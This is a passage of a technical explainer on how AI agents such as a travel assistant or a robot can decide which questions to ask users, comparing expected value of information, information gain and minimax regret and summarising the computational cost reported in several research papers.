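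All of this assumes that the agent makes the best decision it can after hearing the answer. Iqbal and Rainforth study what happens when someone else or a fixed rule determines the action instead. Suppose company policy requires a flight whenever the probability of an early deadline exceeds 0.25, although the train is the better choice up to 0.4. A 60 per cent accurate answer to the noon question carries about 0.02 bits. A "yes" raises the probability just above 0.25, so the company must book the flight even though the train is still better. The company does as badly as it would with an assistant that trusts such answers too much, and would have done better without the question. Iqbal and Rainforth prove that in such cases no measure of uncertainty can represent the value of the data, because more information can make the outcome worse on average.

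### Why people use information gain

Unlike EVOI, information gain requires no planning. The agent only has to update its belief after each possible answer, without a utility function or a list of possible decisions. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (Rainforth, Foster and colleagues, 2023) states that the minimum requirement is a way to simulate the quantity of interest together with the outcomes. It describes information gain as the most widely used criterion in Bayesian experimental design and typically the best performing. Information gain can still take a lot of computation when there are very many possible answers, because the agent then has to estimate the probability of each simulated answer separately. When there are only a few, as in most questions to a user, the agent can go through them all. Information gain is therefore attractive as a substitute for EVOI that needs less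 computation.

Information gain also suits an agent that doesn't yet know what it will have to decide. If the user's next trip is on an airline that lets passengers choose seats, the answer about window and aisle seats will become useful. An EVOI calculation for the present trip leaves out this later use. The assistant could include future trips, but it would have to predict those trips and how much the seat will matter on each.

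Similar reasoning applies to robots that learn a reward function by asking people. Knowledge of what a person wants carries over to a new building, where a policy that worked well in the old one may be useless. In *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues cite Ng and Russell's argument that reward functions are the more robust description of desired behavior.

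Another argument for information gain is that it gives low scores to questions people would answer almost at random. It equals the entropy of the answer minus the average entropy the answer would have if the agent knew the true model, and the subtracted part reflects how unsure the user would be about what to reply. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020) presents this as an advantage for a robot that asks people which of two movements they prefer. An older method, which tried to rule out as many reward functions as possible, could end up asking people to compare a movement with itself. That question has no information gain, but it has no EVOI either.

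*A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024) describes information gain as the state of the art for choosing comparisons in reward learning, and says it beat earlier methods on several measures. But it also cites the main objection, from work by Wilde and others, which found that lowering entropy may be the wrong objective when the goal is something else. In *Amortized Bayesian Experimental Design for Decision-Making* (2024), Huang, Acerbi and colleagues raise the same objection about experiments in general, and train their system to choose experiments for the decision that will follow.

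### Uncertain rewards that are not worth learning

Lindner and colleagues illustrate the objection with a robot that collects food for someone whose tastes it doesn't know. There are four kinds of food on a grid, the robot can take only four steps, and it can ask the person to rate any item. Only two routes could be best. Both pass the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so ratings for those two items can't affect the choice. The robot needs to ask only about the apple and the corn. A method that tries to learn the whole reward function equally well would ask about all four.

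Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, study this problem for agents that incur a fixed penalty each time they observe a reward. At each step the agent picks an action and decides whether to observe the resulting reward, which counts towards its total either way. The setting resembles a clinical trial, where the reward is the patient's outcome and measuring it takes an expensive test. An agent that knows how its environment works can tell that some states are unavoidable. Every game of chess, for example, passes through the starting position exactly once. Learning the reward there can't change what the agent should do, however uncertain the agent is about it.

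To test this, they built an environment with a corridor of length 10 that forks at the end. Only the rewards in the two states after the fork are worth querying. The agent started with the same independent prior for the reward in every state, so a first observation would yield half a bit of information in any of them. Information gain therefore couldn't distinguish the corridor states from the two after the fork.

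Krueger and colleagues compared several ways of deciding when an agent should observe a reward, given that each observation has a cost. Two methods estimated the value of information for each state by comparing the policy of an agent that knows the reward there with the policy of one that doesn't. The number of times the agent then observed that reward was proportional to the estimated value and the number of episodes left, and inversely proportional to the cost. Other methods observed each state's reward N times and then stopped, and some of these used simulations to choose N. Each run lasted 4,096 episodes, and each observation cost either 1 or 10.

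The value-of-information methods did better in the forked corridor because they didn't observe rewards in unavoidable states. In a plain chain of ten states with a reward only at the end, they did worse than the simulation-based methods. Results on a small grid were similar. On the chain, they collected more reward but had less left after the cost of their observations was subtracted. When observations were expensive, never observing rewards did remarkably well there.

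The losses on the chain were due more to the estimates than to EVOI itself. Krueger and colleagues estimated the value of knowing a reward exactly, but each query returned only a single sample of it. They suggest that a setting that made the agent less likely to query might have helped, and they caution against treating the experiments as a rigorous evaluation.

### Choosing without probabilities

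EVOI and information gain both need a belief. If the assistant knows that some users have early deadlines but has no idea how many, it can't calculate either. It can still compare decisions by their *regret*, which is how much worse a decision turns out than the best one for the true model:

R(u, ω) = (max over u′ of V(u′, ω)) − V(u, ω)

The *minimax-regret* decision is the one whose largest regret, over all the models the agent considers possible, is smallest. The travel example gives:

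| Booking | Regret if later is fine | Regret if before noon | Largest regret | Expected regret if the probability of an early deadline is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train | 0 | 6 | 6 | 1.2 |
| Flight | 4 | 0 | 4 | 3.2 |

An assistant that minimizes its largest possible regret books the flight, while one that maximizes expected value books the train. The first would book the flight even if only one user in a thousand had an early deadline, because it ignores how likely each deadline is. But its choice guarantees that no other booking could have served the user better by more than 4.

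If the assistant knows from records of thousands of similar trips that the probability is 0.2, getting this guarantee means choosing a flight worth 2 less than the train on average. But if someone made up the 0.2, the train's expected value of 8 is made up too, while the limit of 4 on the regret still holds.

Minimax regret is less pessimistic than the *maximin* rule, which picks the decision with the best worst-case value. If the flight were worth only 1, maximin would still choose it, because the train might be worth 0. Minimax regret would choose the train, because it could be at most 1 worse than the flight, while the flight could be 9 worse than the train.

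A question is useful to an agent without probabilities if the answer lowers the largest regret. A truthful answer to the noon question lowers it from 4 to 0, and the answer about seats leaves it at 4. The meeting question doesn't help either, despite its EVOI of 0.44. Both kinds of user sometimes say "yes" and sometimes "no", so neither answer rules out a model, and the agent can't use an answer that only makes one model more likely.

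*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2009) used the criterion to decide which rewards an agent should ask about. The agent starts with upper and lower bounds on the reward for each action in each state. It can ask whether a reward is above the midpoint of its range, and either answer halves the range. The paper left unreliable answers for later work.

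They compared two ways of picking the next reward to ask about. One always picked the reward with the widest range, which reduces uncertainty without regard to the decision. The other multiplied the width of each range by how often the agent would collect that reward, either under its current minimax-regret policy or under the policy that could outperform it by the most, so it focused on rewards that could affect the regret.

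The first test used 20 randomly generated MDPs, each with 10 states and 5 actions, and so 50 unknown rewards. When the agent weighted its questions by use, its largest regret fell to zero after fewer than 100 questions on average, which proved that its policy was optimal. By the end, 67.8 per cent of the original uncertainty about the rewards remained, measured by the total width of the ranges. Asking about the widest range reduced uncertainty much further, to 15.6 per cent, but reduced regret more slowly.

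In the second test, which had 90 states and 10 actions, the agent divided computing resources between two servers as demand changed. Regret was almost zero after 200 questions. The agent had asked about 12 per cent of the 900 combinations of state and action, compared with 68 per cent when it used maximin to choose its questions. Minimax regret took much more computation than maximin, and Regan and Boutilier could calculate it exactly only for small MDPs.

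### Asking which side effects are allowed

A robot carrying out a task usually changes other things along the way, and its user may not have said which changes are acceptable. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, consider a robot that has to switch something off in another room. The quickest route crosses a clean carpet. Other routes involve moving boxes, which may hold something fragile, or opening a door. The robot may change something only if it knows the user permits it. It can ask one question before it sets off, covering at most k of the things it is unsure about.

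The robot first works out which things are worth asking about. It plans as if everything were permitted and finds that it would cross the carpet. It then plans again with the carpet forbidden, notes what it would change instead, and repeats this until it finds nothing new. In the example, this leaves the carpet, two boxes and one door. It drops a third box and another door because no good plan would touch them, whatever the user said.

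It then asks the question with the smallest maximum regret. A question's maximum regret is the largest improvement over it that a different question of the same size could have led to, across all possible sets of permissions.

The experiment used a 6 × 6 grid with 10 carpets in random places. The robot received no penalty for crossing a carpet and a random penalty between 0 and 1 for crossing any other square. The left column and top row never had carpets, so the robot always had one safe route. Over 1,500 trials, Zhang and colleagues compared their algorithm with an exhaustive search, a greedy heuristic from earlier work, random questions and no question.

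The algorithm always found a question as good as the one exhaustive search found, and took much less time than exhaustive search as k grew. The greedy heuristic often did equally well when k was small, but did worse as k increased. The gap was largest when the robot could ask about 4 carpets and all 10 were relevant. When the robot could ask about nearly all of them, even random questions did well.

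In a variant with doors, the greedy heuristic used both parts of a two-part question on the same door: whether the robot could open the door and whether it could leave the door open. The better question, chosen by minimax regret, covered the door and the carpet. Closing a door takes only one more step, so permission to leave it open was worth less than permission to cross the carpet.

Zhang and colleagues also gave the user a fixed probability of permitting each change, and scored the questions by expected regret. Their method beat the greedy heuristic except when the probability was close to 0 or 1. They didn't compare it with the question that had the highest EVOI, which by definition would have had the lowest expected regret, so the experiment doesn't measure how much value the robot loses by ignoring the probabilities.

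The robot's safety doesn't depend on which criterion it uses to choose questions. If it chooses a question poorly, it may not find a shorter route, but it still won't touch anything without permission. A follow-up, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, covers the harder case where the robot has no safe route to begin with. There the robot must keep asking until it finds a safe plan or proves that none exists. It aims to do this in the fewest questions on average, which again requires probabilities.

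## Why does each possible answer need its own planning computation?

Unlike information gain, EVOI depends on what the agent would do with its new belief, and the agent has to plan to find that out. Planning has been trivial for the travel assistant so far. Suppose it now has to arrange a business tour of a dozen cities, and finding the best itinerary takes it an hour. To value one yes-or-no question about the tour, it has to:

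1. work out the probability of each answer from its current belief
2. update the belief by Bayes' rule, once for "yes" and once for "no"
3. find the best itinerary, and its value, under each of the two new beliefs
4. average the two values, weighted by the probabilities of the answers, and subtract the value of the best itinerary without asking

The two searches for an itinerary take two hours, and the rest is usually quick. Computing the value without asking takes a third hour, but the assistant does this only once, however many questions it considers. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2017), in *Approximately-Optimal Queries for Planning in Reward-Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, say this way of choosing a question is straightforward but takes a lot of computation.

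A question with k possible answers takes k belief updates and k planning runs, plus one run for the prior that serves every question. Two answers that lead to the same belief can share a run, and an answer that leaves the belief unchanged can reuse the run for the prior.

Cohn gives the computation needed to value one question as O(kBΠ∗), where B is the computation for a belief update and Π∗ is the computation for planning under a posterior. The O notation leaves out constant factors and smaller terms, including the planning run for the prior. The formula multiplies B by Π∗, but an agent that updates its belief and then plans only has to add them. The steps above therefore take k(B + Π∗) + Π∗, and Cohn's product is a looser upper limit. Both expressions include kΠ∗, which accounts for most of the computation when planning is slow. Comparing several questions multiplies the total by the number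 of questions.

Predicting the answer can take planning too. Cohn also studies questions of the form "What would you do in this situation?" To predict the reply under a given model, the agent has to know how good each action would be under that model, so it must first solve every model it considers possible. If the list of models is short, the agent can do this once and store the results.

### Why the agent can't average first

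The agent must plan separately for each answer because EVOI depends on the average value of the best decision for each answer. Averaging over the answers first and planning once would save most of this work, but the agent would then have to use the same decision whatever the answer. By Jensen's inequality, the expected value of that decision can't exceed the average from planning separately. It equals V∗(ψ), the value of deciding without asking, so the agent would calculate an EVOI of zero for every question.

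For the question about the meeting, averaging over the possible answers before planning gives 8, the same value the assistant had before asking. The entire gain of 0.44 comes from the planning run for "yes", which switches the booking to the flight. The assistant had to do both runs to find this out.

### Why there is no general shortcut

An invented example shows that no method can find the EVOI for every problem without finding the best decision after each answer.

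Suppose the tour has an even chance of being cancelled. If it goes ahead, staying at home is worth 0, each itinerary is worth between 0 and 1, and the best one is worth v, which the assistant doesn't know yet. If the tour is cancelled, staying at home is worth 3 and every itinerary is worth 0.

| Decision | Tour goes ahead (probability 0.5) | Tour is off (probability 0.5) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
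| Best itinerary | v | 0 | v/2, so at most 0.5 |
| Stay at home | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |

Without asking, the assistant should keep its user at home, and it can tell this without looking at a single itinerary. Now suppose it can ask whether the tour is going ahead. After a "yes" it would choose the best itinerary, worth v, and after a "no" it would choose to stay at home, worth 3. So

EVOI = 0.5 × v + 0.5 × 3 − 1.5 = v/2

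Anyone who knows the EVOI can double it to get v, the value of the best itinerary. The tour could be replaced by any planning problem with values between 0 and 1, and adding the option of staying at home takes almost no work. A fast method for computing EVOI would therefore also find the optimal value of any such problem quickly. An EVOI accurate to within 0.01 gives v to within 0.02, so approximating the EVOI is about as hard as approximating v.

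The example also shows that computing the value of a question can be much harder than deciding what to do without asking it. The assistant can decide to stay at home without any planning, but it has to solve the whole tour to know whether asking is worth an interruption. If there were more possible answers, each leading to an unrelated tour, the EVOI would be a weighted sum of the tours' optimal values, and an error in any of them would affect the EVOI.

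How serious this is depends on the type of planning problem. *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Probine and colleagues, 2026) summarizes what is known for agents that act for a fixed number of steps. If the agent can always see which state it is in, as in an ordinary MDP, planning time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. If it can never see its state, planning is NP-complete, and Bovy and colleagues prove that this is also true when it sees its state with a fixed probability at each step. If it receives only general clues about its state, planning is PSPACE-complete, which most computer scientists believe is harder than NP-complete. By the argument above, computing EVOI is at least as hard as planning in each case.

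This worst-case result rules out a shortcut that works for every problem, but a particular problem may still have structure that the agent can use.

### Uncertain rewards are easier than uncertain transitions

In the tour example, the answer identified the true model. Most answers leave several models possible, so the agent has to find the best single policy for all of them. The difficulty of this depends on which parts of the models differ.

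Suppose the assistant knows how the transport network behaves but not how much its user would gain from each stop. The models then share their transitions and differ only in their rewards. A given policy has the same chance of reaching each stop under every model, so averaging its value over the models only averages the rewards:

Σ ψ(ω) · V(π, ω) = V(π, r̄), where r̄(s) = Σ ψ(ω) · r(s, ω), summing over all models ω

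Here r(s, ω) is the reward for reaching state s under model ω, and V(π, r̄) is the value of policy π in a single MDP with the averaged rewards r̄. Grand-Clément (2026) derives this in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* from the fact that expected total reward is linear in the rewards. For each possible answer, the agent averages the rewards under its posterior and solves one ordinary MDP. Planning takes the same work whether the belief covers two models or a thousand, so a question with k possible answers takes k ordinary planning runs.

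Averaging fails when the models differ in their transitions. Suppose a journey needs two trains on the same line, and there is an even chance that a strike has stopped the whole line. Arriving by train is worth 10. A coach that leaves at the same time is certain to arrive and is worth 4. The trains get the user there half the time, so they are worth 5, which is better than the coach. If the assistant averages the transition probabilities, it treats the two trains as independent, each running with probability 0.5, so both run with probability 0.25. The trains then appear to be worth only 2.5, and the assistant books the coach.

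Averaging fails here because it treats the two trains as independent, when the second is certain to run if the first does. The same error can occur with a single unknown transition if the agent can return to it. A ticket machine that is either working or broken will give the same result however often the user tries it, but in the averaged model each attempt has an independent chance of success.

Without averaging, the problem becomes much harder. Grand-Clément notes that finding the best policy is NP-hard even for two equally likely models, although each model alone would be an easy MDP. Su and Petrik (2024), in *Solving Multi-Model MDPs by Coordinate Ascent and Dynamic Programming*, study policies that depend only on the current state and time, and finding the best of these is also NP-hard. Part of the difficulty is that reaching a state is evidence about which model is true. For example,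 a user who has got off the first train knows there is no strike. An earlier method ignored this evidence and weighted the models by their initial probabilities throughout. Su and Petrik's algorithm adjusts the weights for each state and time, and they prove that it never does worse than the earlier method. However, it guarantees only a local maximum, which is a policy that the algorithm's steps can no longer improve.

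An agent that is unsure about transitions will therefore usually plan only approximately after each answer, so its EVOI estimate will be approximate too. The estimate can even be negative if the planner finds a worse policy after an answer than the one the agent already had. The agent can prevent this by always including its current policy among the candidates.

### Expected Myopic Gain

*Selecting Operator Queries using Expected Myopic Gain* (Cohn, Maxim and colleagues, 2010) applied EVOI to agents that plan in MDPs. It built on *Model based Bayesian Exploration* (Dearden, Friedman and Andre, 1999), which used the value of information to decide which actions a learning agent should try. Expected Myopic Gain (EMG) instead measures the EVOI of questions to a human operator, where the agent's decision is which policy to follow. The method is "myopic" because it assumes that the agent asks only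 one question and never changes its policy again after the answer. Under those conditions, the question with the highest EMG minus the cost of asking is optimal.

The agent could ask for the transition probabilities of one action in one state, or for the probabilities of the possible rewards in one state. The answers can take infinitely many values, so the agent could not plan for every one. Instead, it sampled possible answers and planned once for each, using an MDP averaged over its beliefs. This method is exact for unknown rewards. For unknown transitions, it is exact if the agent can never return to a state and its beliefs about different transitions are independent; otherwise it is an approximation.

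Cohn and colleagues tested the method on two small problems. The first was a tree in which the agent took two actions and ended in one of four final states. In the tests where the agent was unsure about transitions, it knew that two of these states were worth 0.4 and 1 and that the other two were worth nothing. The second problem was a grid of nine squares, where the agent could move back and forth on its way to a goal. For each type of question, they drew 10,000 MDPs from the agent's prior, let the agent ask one question about each, and measured how much the answer improved its policy. They repeated this ten times and averaged the results.

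| Problem and type of question | Random question | EMG | Best single question in hindsight | Best question for each MDP in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree, transitions | 0.0137 | 0.0202 | 0.0203 | 0.0473 |
| Grid, transitions | 0.382 | 0.715 | 0.740 | 3.12 |
| Tree, rewards | 0.0530 | 0.0576 | 0.0586 | 0.127 |
| Grid, rewards | 0.851 | 1.23 | 1.34 | 4.04 |

EMG's choice was close to the best single question that could be picked after seeing all the MDPs. In the grid, it asked about the square on the best route where a wrong move would do most harm, and gained almost twice as much as a random question about transitions. But for rewards in the tree, it gained only about 9 per cent more than a random question. When questions are this similar in value and planning takes a lot of computation, an agent might reasonably pick one at random.

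The method was less accurate when the agent kept learning after the answer. For transitions in the tree, it predicted a gain of 0.0212, close to the actual gain of 0.0202. But if the agent also unexpectedly received the answers to random questions, its own question added only 0.0164 with one extra answer and 0.0121 with two. The agent would therefore have overvalued the answer to its own question.

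The agent can also use the planning runs to tell whether it needs to ask yet. If the best policies after every answer begin with the same action, the agent can take that action first and ask later, when it knows more about where it has ended up. In the grid, this rule raised the gain for questions about transitions from 0.715 to 0.869. It made no difference for questions about rewards, which were useful from the start.

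### When the answer takes time to arrive

So far, the agent has waited for the answer before doing anything. But a user may take an hour to reply, and the cheapest seats may be gone by then. The travel assistant could book a hotel in the meantime if the user will need it whichever way they travel. It should avoid buying the train ticket if the answer might show that the user needs to fly.

In *Planning Delayed-Response Queries and Transient Policies under Reward Uncertainty* (2012), Cohn, Durfee and Singh describe how an agent can jointly plan what to ask and how to act while it waits for the answer. The value of asking a question and following a particular waiting policy has three parts: the cost of the question, the reward the agent expects while it waits, and the value of the best policy after the answer, starting from wherever the agent is by then. The third part takes the most computation,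 because the agent needs the best value under every possible posterior, for every state it might have reached when the answer arrives. It then uses these values as final rewards in a further planning run that finds the best waiting policy. It repeats all this for each question and picks the best combination of question and waiting policy.

They tested this on an agent that had to assemble a machine from three components, each of which came in three types. The agent was unsure which types its user preferred, couldn't change a component's type after choosing it, and lost 0.2 for every step it took. It could ask the user what to do about one component, and the answer came two steps later.

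Over 180 trials, the agent did best when it planned what to ask together with what to do while waiting for the answer. It would ask about a component it was unsure of, and meanwhile settle one it was fairly sure of. It did less well when it chose a question but otherwise kept to its original plan, because the answer to the most useful question could arrive after it had settled the component the question was about. The worst strategy was to ask and do nothing until the answer came, which was worse than not asking because the harm from the delay outweighed the benefit of the answer.

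Planning for every answer to every question meant evaluating 382 posteriors, only 10 of them distinct, for each state the agent could reach. Cohn and colleagues grouped posteriors with similar average rewards and planned once for each group. With 20 groups, the agent did almost as well as with all 382 posteriors and took about 30 per cent of the computing time. Grouping is an approximation unless the posteriors in each group are identical.

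They also proved that if two sets of average rewards differ by at most ε anywhere, the values of their best policies differ by at most ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. This is because an error of ε at every step, discounted over time, adds up to ε + γε + γ²ε + ... = ε/(1 − γ). With γ at 0.9, a difference of 0.01 in the rewards can change the best value by at most 0.1.

### When the agent can skip some of the planning

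That limit can also show that a question isn't worth a planning run. If an answer would change the average rewards by at most ε, the value of the best policy can rise by at most ε/(1 − γ), and the value of the agent's current policy can fall by at most the same amount. The answer can therefore gain the agent no more than 2ε/(1 − γ). If this bound is below the cost of asking for every possible answer, the agent can drop the question after updating its belief, without planning. With ε at 0.01 and γ at 0.9, it could drop any question that costs more than 0.2. The test works only when the uncertainty is about rewards, and it becomes weak when γ is close to 1. With γ at 0.99, the bound for the same answers rises to 2.

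An agent that knows the exact boundary at which its decision would change can ignore any question whose answers all leave its belief on the same side. With two models, the boundary is a single number, like the travel assistant's threshold of 0.4, but finding it with many models and policies can take as much work as the planning it was supposed to save.

The expected value of perfect information is another upper limit on the value of a question. Computing it takes one planning run per model, and the agent can reuse those runs for every question. The runs also avoid the difficulty with uncertain transitions, because each one plans for a single known MDP. But the agent needs a short list of models, or a sample of them.

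Agents can also reuse earlier solutions. Dearden and colleagues sampled MDPs from the agent's belief, solved each one, and used the solutions to estimate the value of perfect information about each action. When new evidence arrived, one method kept the solved MDPs and changed only their weights, according to how well each had predicted the evidence. When too few of the sampled MDPs remain plausible, the agent has to draw and solve new ones. Another method "repaired" each MDP by changing only the transition and reward that the evidence concerned, then updating the values of the affected states. Repair suits evidence that concerns only a small part of the problem.

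In a 56-state maze, solving new samples every time gave the best results but took about ten times as much computation as repair. Reweighting halved the computation, but it was slow to settle on a good policy and in some runs never did.

Cohn stored the solution for every reward function the agent considered possible, which made belief updates fast. But the agent still has to plan after each answer. Most answers leave several reward functions possible, and their average is usually not one the agent has solved, so the best policy for that average may not be among the stored ones.

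If there are only a few decisions, the agent can avoid this problem by storing the value of every decision under every model. For 50 itineraries and 1,000 models, that is 50,000 numbers. After each answer, the agent only has to reweight the models, average each itinerary's values and pick the itinerary with the highest average. This is still a planning computation for each answer, but a very quick one. An agent that chooses among all the policies of an MDP usually can't use this method, because there are far too many policies to list.

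Such an agent can make a shortlist of policies instead, and calculate EVOI as if these were its only options. If the shortlist includes its current best policy, the result can't be higher than the true EVOI, because planning in full would find a policy at least as good after each answer. The agent has a lower limit from the shortlist and an upper limit from perfect information. It should ask if the lower limit is above the cost of the question, and shouldn't ask if the upper limit is below it. It has to plan in full only when the cost falls between the two.

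## How does the cost grow with the number of questions, answers and rounds?

In exhaustive search, an agent values every question in its set Q before choosing one. If each question has k possible answers, this takes |Q| × k planning runs, plus the one for the prior. Suppose the assistant arranging the business tour gets a faster planner that needs only 30 seconds per run. With 500 questions and 4 possible answers to each, it would need 60,000 seconds, or nearly 17 hours, to choose a question. The answer would change its belief, so choosing a second question would take another 17 hours.

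The work grows linearly, so doubling the number of questions or the number of answers doubles it. The planning runs are independent, so a hundred computers could share them and finish in ten minutes. But question sets are often far larger than 500, and looking several questions ahead multiplies the work by |Q| × k again for each extra round.

Cohn calls a method for choosing questions efficient if the number of planning runs doesn't depend on the size of the question set. The definition counts only planning runs, so an efficient method may still look at every question, as long as it does something quicker than planning with each. Exhaustive search always finds the best question but isn't efficient. Picking a question at random is efficient because it takes no planning, but if only one question in the set has any value, the expected EVOI of a random pick falls towards zero as the set grows.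 Cohn therefore also wants a guarantee about how the chosen question compares with the best one.

### Questions built from parts

Question sets become huge when a program builds questions by combining parts. A decision question offers the user k of the agent's possible decisions and asks which is best, so there is one such question for every way of picking k decisions. Planning is quick when the agent only has to compare options on a list, so the last column of this table allows just a millisecond per run:

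| Decision question | Number of questions | Planning runs | Time at 1 millisecond per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of 2, out of 100 options | 4,950 | 9,900 | 10 seconds |
| Which of 3, out of 100 options | 161,700 | 485,100 | 8 minutes |
| Which of 2, out of 1,000 options | 499,500 | 999,000 | 17 minutes |
| Which of 3, out of 1,000 options | 166,167,000 | 498,501,000 | 5.8 days |

At 30 seconds per run, the last row would take more than 470 years.

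The number of questions grows even faster when they compare policies, because the number of policies is exponential in the number of states. With 4 actions and 20 states, there are about a trillion policies and about 6 × 10^23 questions of the form "Which of these two policies do you prefer?" Adding one more state multiplies the number of questions by 16.

Some question sets are infinite. An agent could ask whether the reward in some state is above 0.5, 0.51 or any other number. It can make this set finite by allowing only certain thresholds. With 20 unknown rewards and 100 thresholds for each, it would have 2,000 questions, though the best threshold might lie between two of the allowed ones. An agent could also ask what the user would do in a particular state, which gives as many questions as there are states. In a simulated driving task that Cohn used, the speeds of the other cars could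 take any value in a range, so the agent had infinitely many states to ask about and could compute the value of only a sample of those questions.

### Several questions at once

An agent can also ask the user several questions at once, as on a form. A form with m yes-or-no questions has 2^m possible sets of answers, and the best decision may differ for each. Computing the value of a 10-question form can therefore take 1,024 planning runs, and a 20-question form can take more than a million.

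The number of possible forms also grows exponentially with the number of questions, since each question can be on the form or off it. Bilgic and Getoor (2007), in *VOILA*, studied this problem for programs that pay for each test they run before classifying something, such as a patient's illness. They used the dependencies between tests to skip some of the sets. Their example has four tests and so 16 possible sets. The second test adds no information once the result of the first is known, so a set with both is worth no more than the same set without the second. The fourth test is uninformative unless the program also has the result of the third. This leaves 9 sets to value. The savings were substantial on five real datasets, but the number of sets is still exponential in the worst case.

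### Several rounds

Usually an agent can hear one answer before it chooses the next question. To plan ahead for up to n questions, it has to work out what each belief would be worth if it still had some questions left. Write W(ψ, n) for the value of belief ψ with n questions left, and c(q) for the cost of question q. With no questions left, the agent has to decide, so W(ψ, 0) = V∗(ψ). Otherwise it can decide now or ask the best next question:

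W(ψ, n) = the larger of V∗(ψ) and max over q of [Σ Pr(q = j) · W(ψ | q = j, n − 1) − c(q)], summing over the answers j = 1 to k

Each round replaces every belief with |Q| × k new ones, so after n rounds there are (|Q|k)^n final beliefs to plan for. With 20 yes-or-no questions and 30 seconds per run:

| Rounds | Final beliefs | Planning time | Final beliefs if order is ignored and no question repeats | Planning time |
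|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 20 minutes | 40 | 20 minutes |
| 2 | 1,600 | 13 hours | 760 | 6 hours |
| 3 | 64,000 | 22 days | 9,120 | 3 days |
| 4 | 2,560,000 | 2.4 years | 77,520 | 27 days |

The figures in the right-hand columns are based on the fact that Bayes' rule gives the same belief whichever answer came first. An agent that stores its results can therefore plan once for "yes to A, no to B" and reuse the result for "no to B, yes to A". This saves a lot of computation, but ten rounds would still produce about 189 million final beliefs.

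The usual way to limit the computation is one-step choice, in which the agent values each question as if it were the last and recalculates after every answer. Three rounds then take 3 × 40 = 120 runs, or one hour. In *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information*, which first appeared in 1991, Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton (2013) point out that this procedure is inconsistent, because the agent assumes it will act after one answer but can then ask again.

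### When no single question is worth asking

One-step choice fails when answers are useful only in combination. Suppose the assistant has to order taxis for its user and a colleague, who land at the same time. Each is equally likely to be going to the hotel or the office, independently of the other. The right choice is one taxi if they are going to the same place and two if they are not. The company scores the right choice at 10 and the wrong one at 0.

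| User's destination | Colleague's destination | One taxi | Two taxis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel | Hotel | 10 | 0 |
| Hotel | Office | 0 | 10 |
| Office | Hotel | 0 | 10 |
| Office | Office | 10 | 0 |

If the assistant asks nothing, either choice is worth 5. If it learns that the user is going to the hotel, the colleague is still equally likely to be going to either place, so either choice is still worth 5. The same is true if it learns only the colleague's destination. Each question alone has an EVOI of 0, but the two answers together raise the value to 10, so the pair has an EVOI of 5. If each question reduced the value by 1, asking both would leave a net gain of 3, but an assistant using one-step choice would ask neither.

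In the literature on the value of information, such signals are called *complements*. Signals are *substitutes* if having one makes the other less useful. *Informational Substitutes* (2017) gives an example in which the same two signals can be either, depending on the decision. Each signal fully reveals one fact and contains half of the information needed to work out a second. If the reward for predicting the first fact is slightly larger, one signal is worth as much as both. If the reward for predicting the second is slightly larger, the signals are complements. An agent therefore can't tell which questions are more useful together without considering what it has to decide.

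Noisy answers to a single question can also be complements. If answers are right only 70 per cent of the time, the noon question has an EVOI of zero, because a "yes" raises the probability of an early deadline to 0.37, just below the threshold of 0.4. But if the assistant can ask two people who know the deadline and make mistakes independently, two "yes" answers raise the probability to 0.58, which is enough to switch to the flight. Asking both people therefore has an EVOI of 0.3.

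Krause and Guestrin (2009), in *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models*, use a similar case to prove that the value of information doesn't always have diminishing returns. An agent can label an item as one of two equally likely types, or give no label. It gains 1 for a correct label, loses 3 for a wrong one, and gets 0 for no label. One observation that is right three times in four is worth nothing, because 3/4 × 1 − 1/4 × 3 = 0. Two such observations are worth 6/16, because the agent can label the item when they agree and give no label when they don't. This matters for one-step choice because diminishing returns would guarantee that picking observations one at a time achieves at least about 63 per cent of the best possible value.

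*Semi-Myopic Sensing Plans for Value Optimization* (Tolpin and Shimony, 2009) gives an example in which an agent can measure the same item repeatedly. The agent must choose between an item worth 0.5 for certain and one that has about a 16 per cent chance of being worth 1 and is otherwise worth 0. Measurements of the second item are very noisy, and a single one is worth less than it costs. An agent that considers only the next measurement therefore takes the safe item at once, although several measurements in a row would be worth their total cost. The value added by each measurement rises through the third and then falls.

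Tolpin and Shimony ran into this problem while tuning the settings of imaging machines. One-step choice rarely selected a poorly understood setting to measure, even one likely to prove best after enough measurements. In one typical case it selected only settings that were already well understood and ended up with an inferior focal length. They also ran simulations with randomly generated items and utility ranging from 0 to 1. An agent that considered measuring an item several times did better than one-step choice by 0.15 on average with two items, and by 0.27 with four.

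Elsewhere, one-step choice has done well. Heckerman and colleagues cite a 1968 study by Gorry in which it did not significantly reduce the accuracy of a program for diagnosing congenital heart disease. Cohn tested it on the small tree and grid problems used for Expected Myopic Gain, this time with two questions in a row:

| Problem and type of question | Two random questions | Two one-step choices | Best fixed pair in hindsight |
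|---|---|---|---|
| Tree, transitions | 0.0254 | 0.0386 | 0.0379 |
| Grid, transitions | 0.640 | 1.17 | 1.25 |
| Tree, rewards | 0.0907 | 0.0960 | 0.0968 |
| Grid, rewards | 1.60 | 2.31 | 2.13 |

One-step choice beat the best fixed pair of questions in two of the four tests, which was possible because its second question depended on the first answer. Cohn didn't compare it with the best plan that also adapts the second question, because there were infinitely many possible answers and so no way to list all such plans.

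These results differ because the problems differ. In the tree and the grid, a single answer could change the policy, so one-step choice could find a question with positive value. One-step choice fails when the current decision is safe enough that only several answers together can change it.

### Asking as a planning problem

Choosing questions several rounds ahead is itself a planning problem, with asking as one of the available actions. Craig Boutilier set it out in this way in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (2002). A *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP) is an MDP in which the agent can't see the state directly. It receives observations that depend on the state, and uses them to maintain a belief about it. In Boutilier's formulation:

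- The hidden state is the user's true utility function, which never changes.
- The actions are all the questions and all the decisions.
- A question has a cost, and its answer is the observation.
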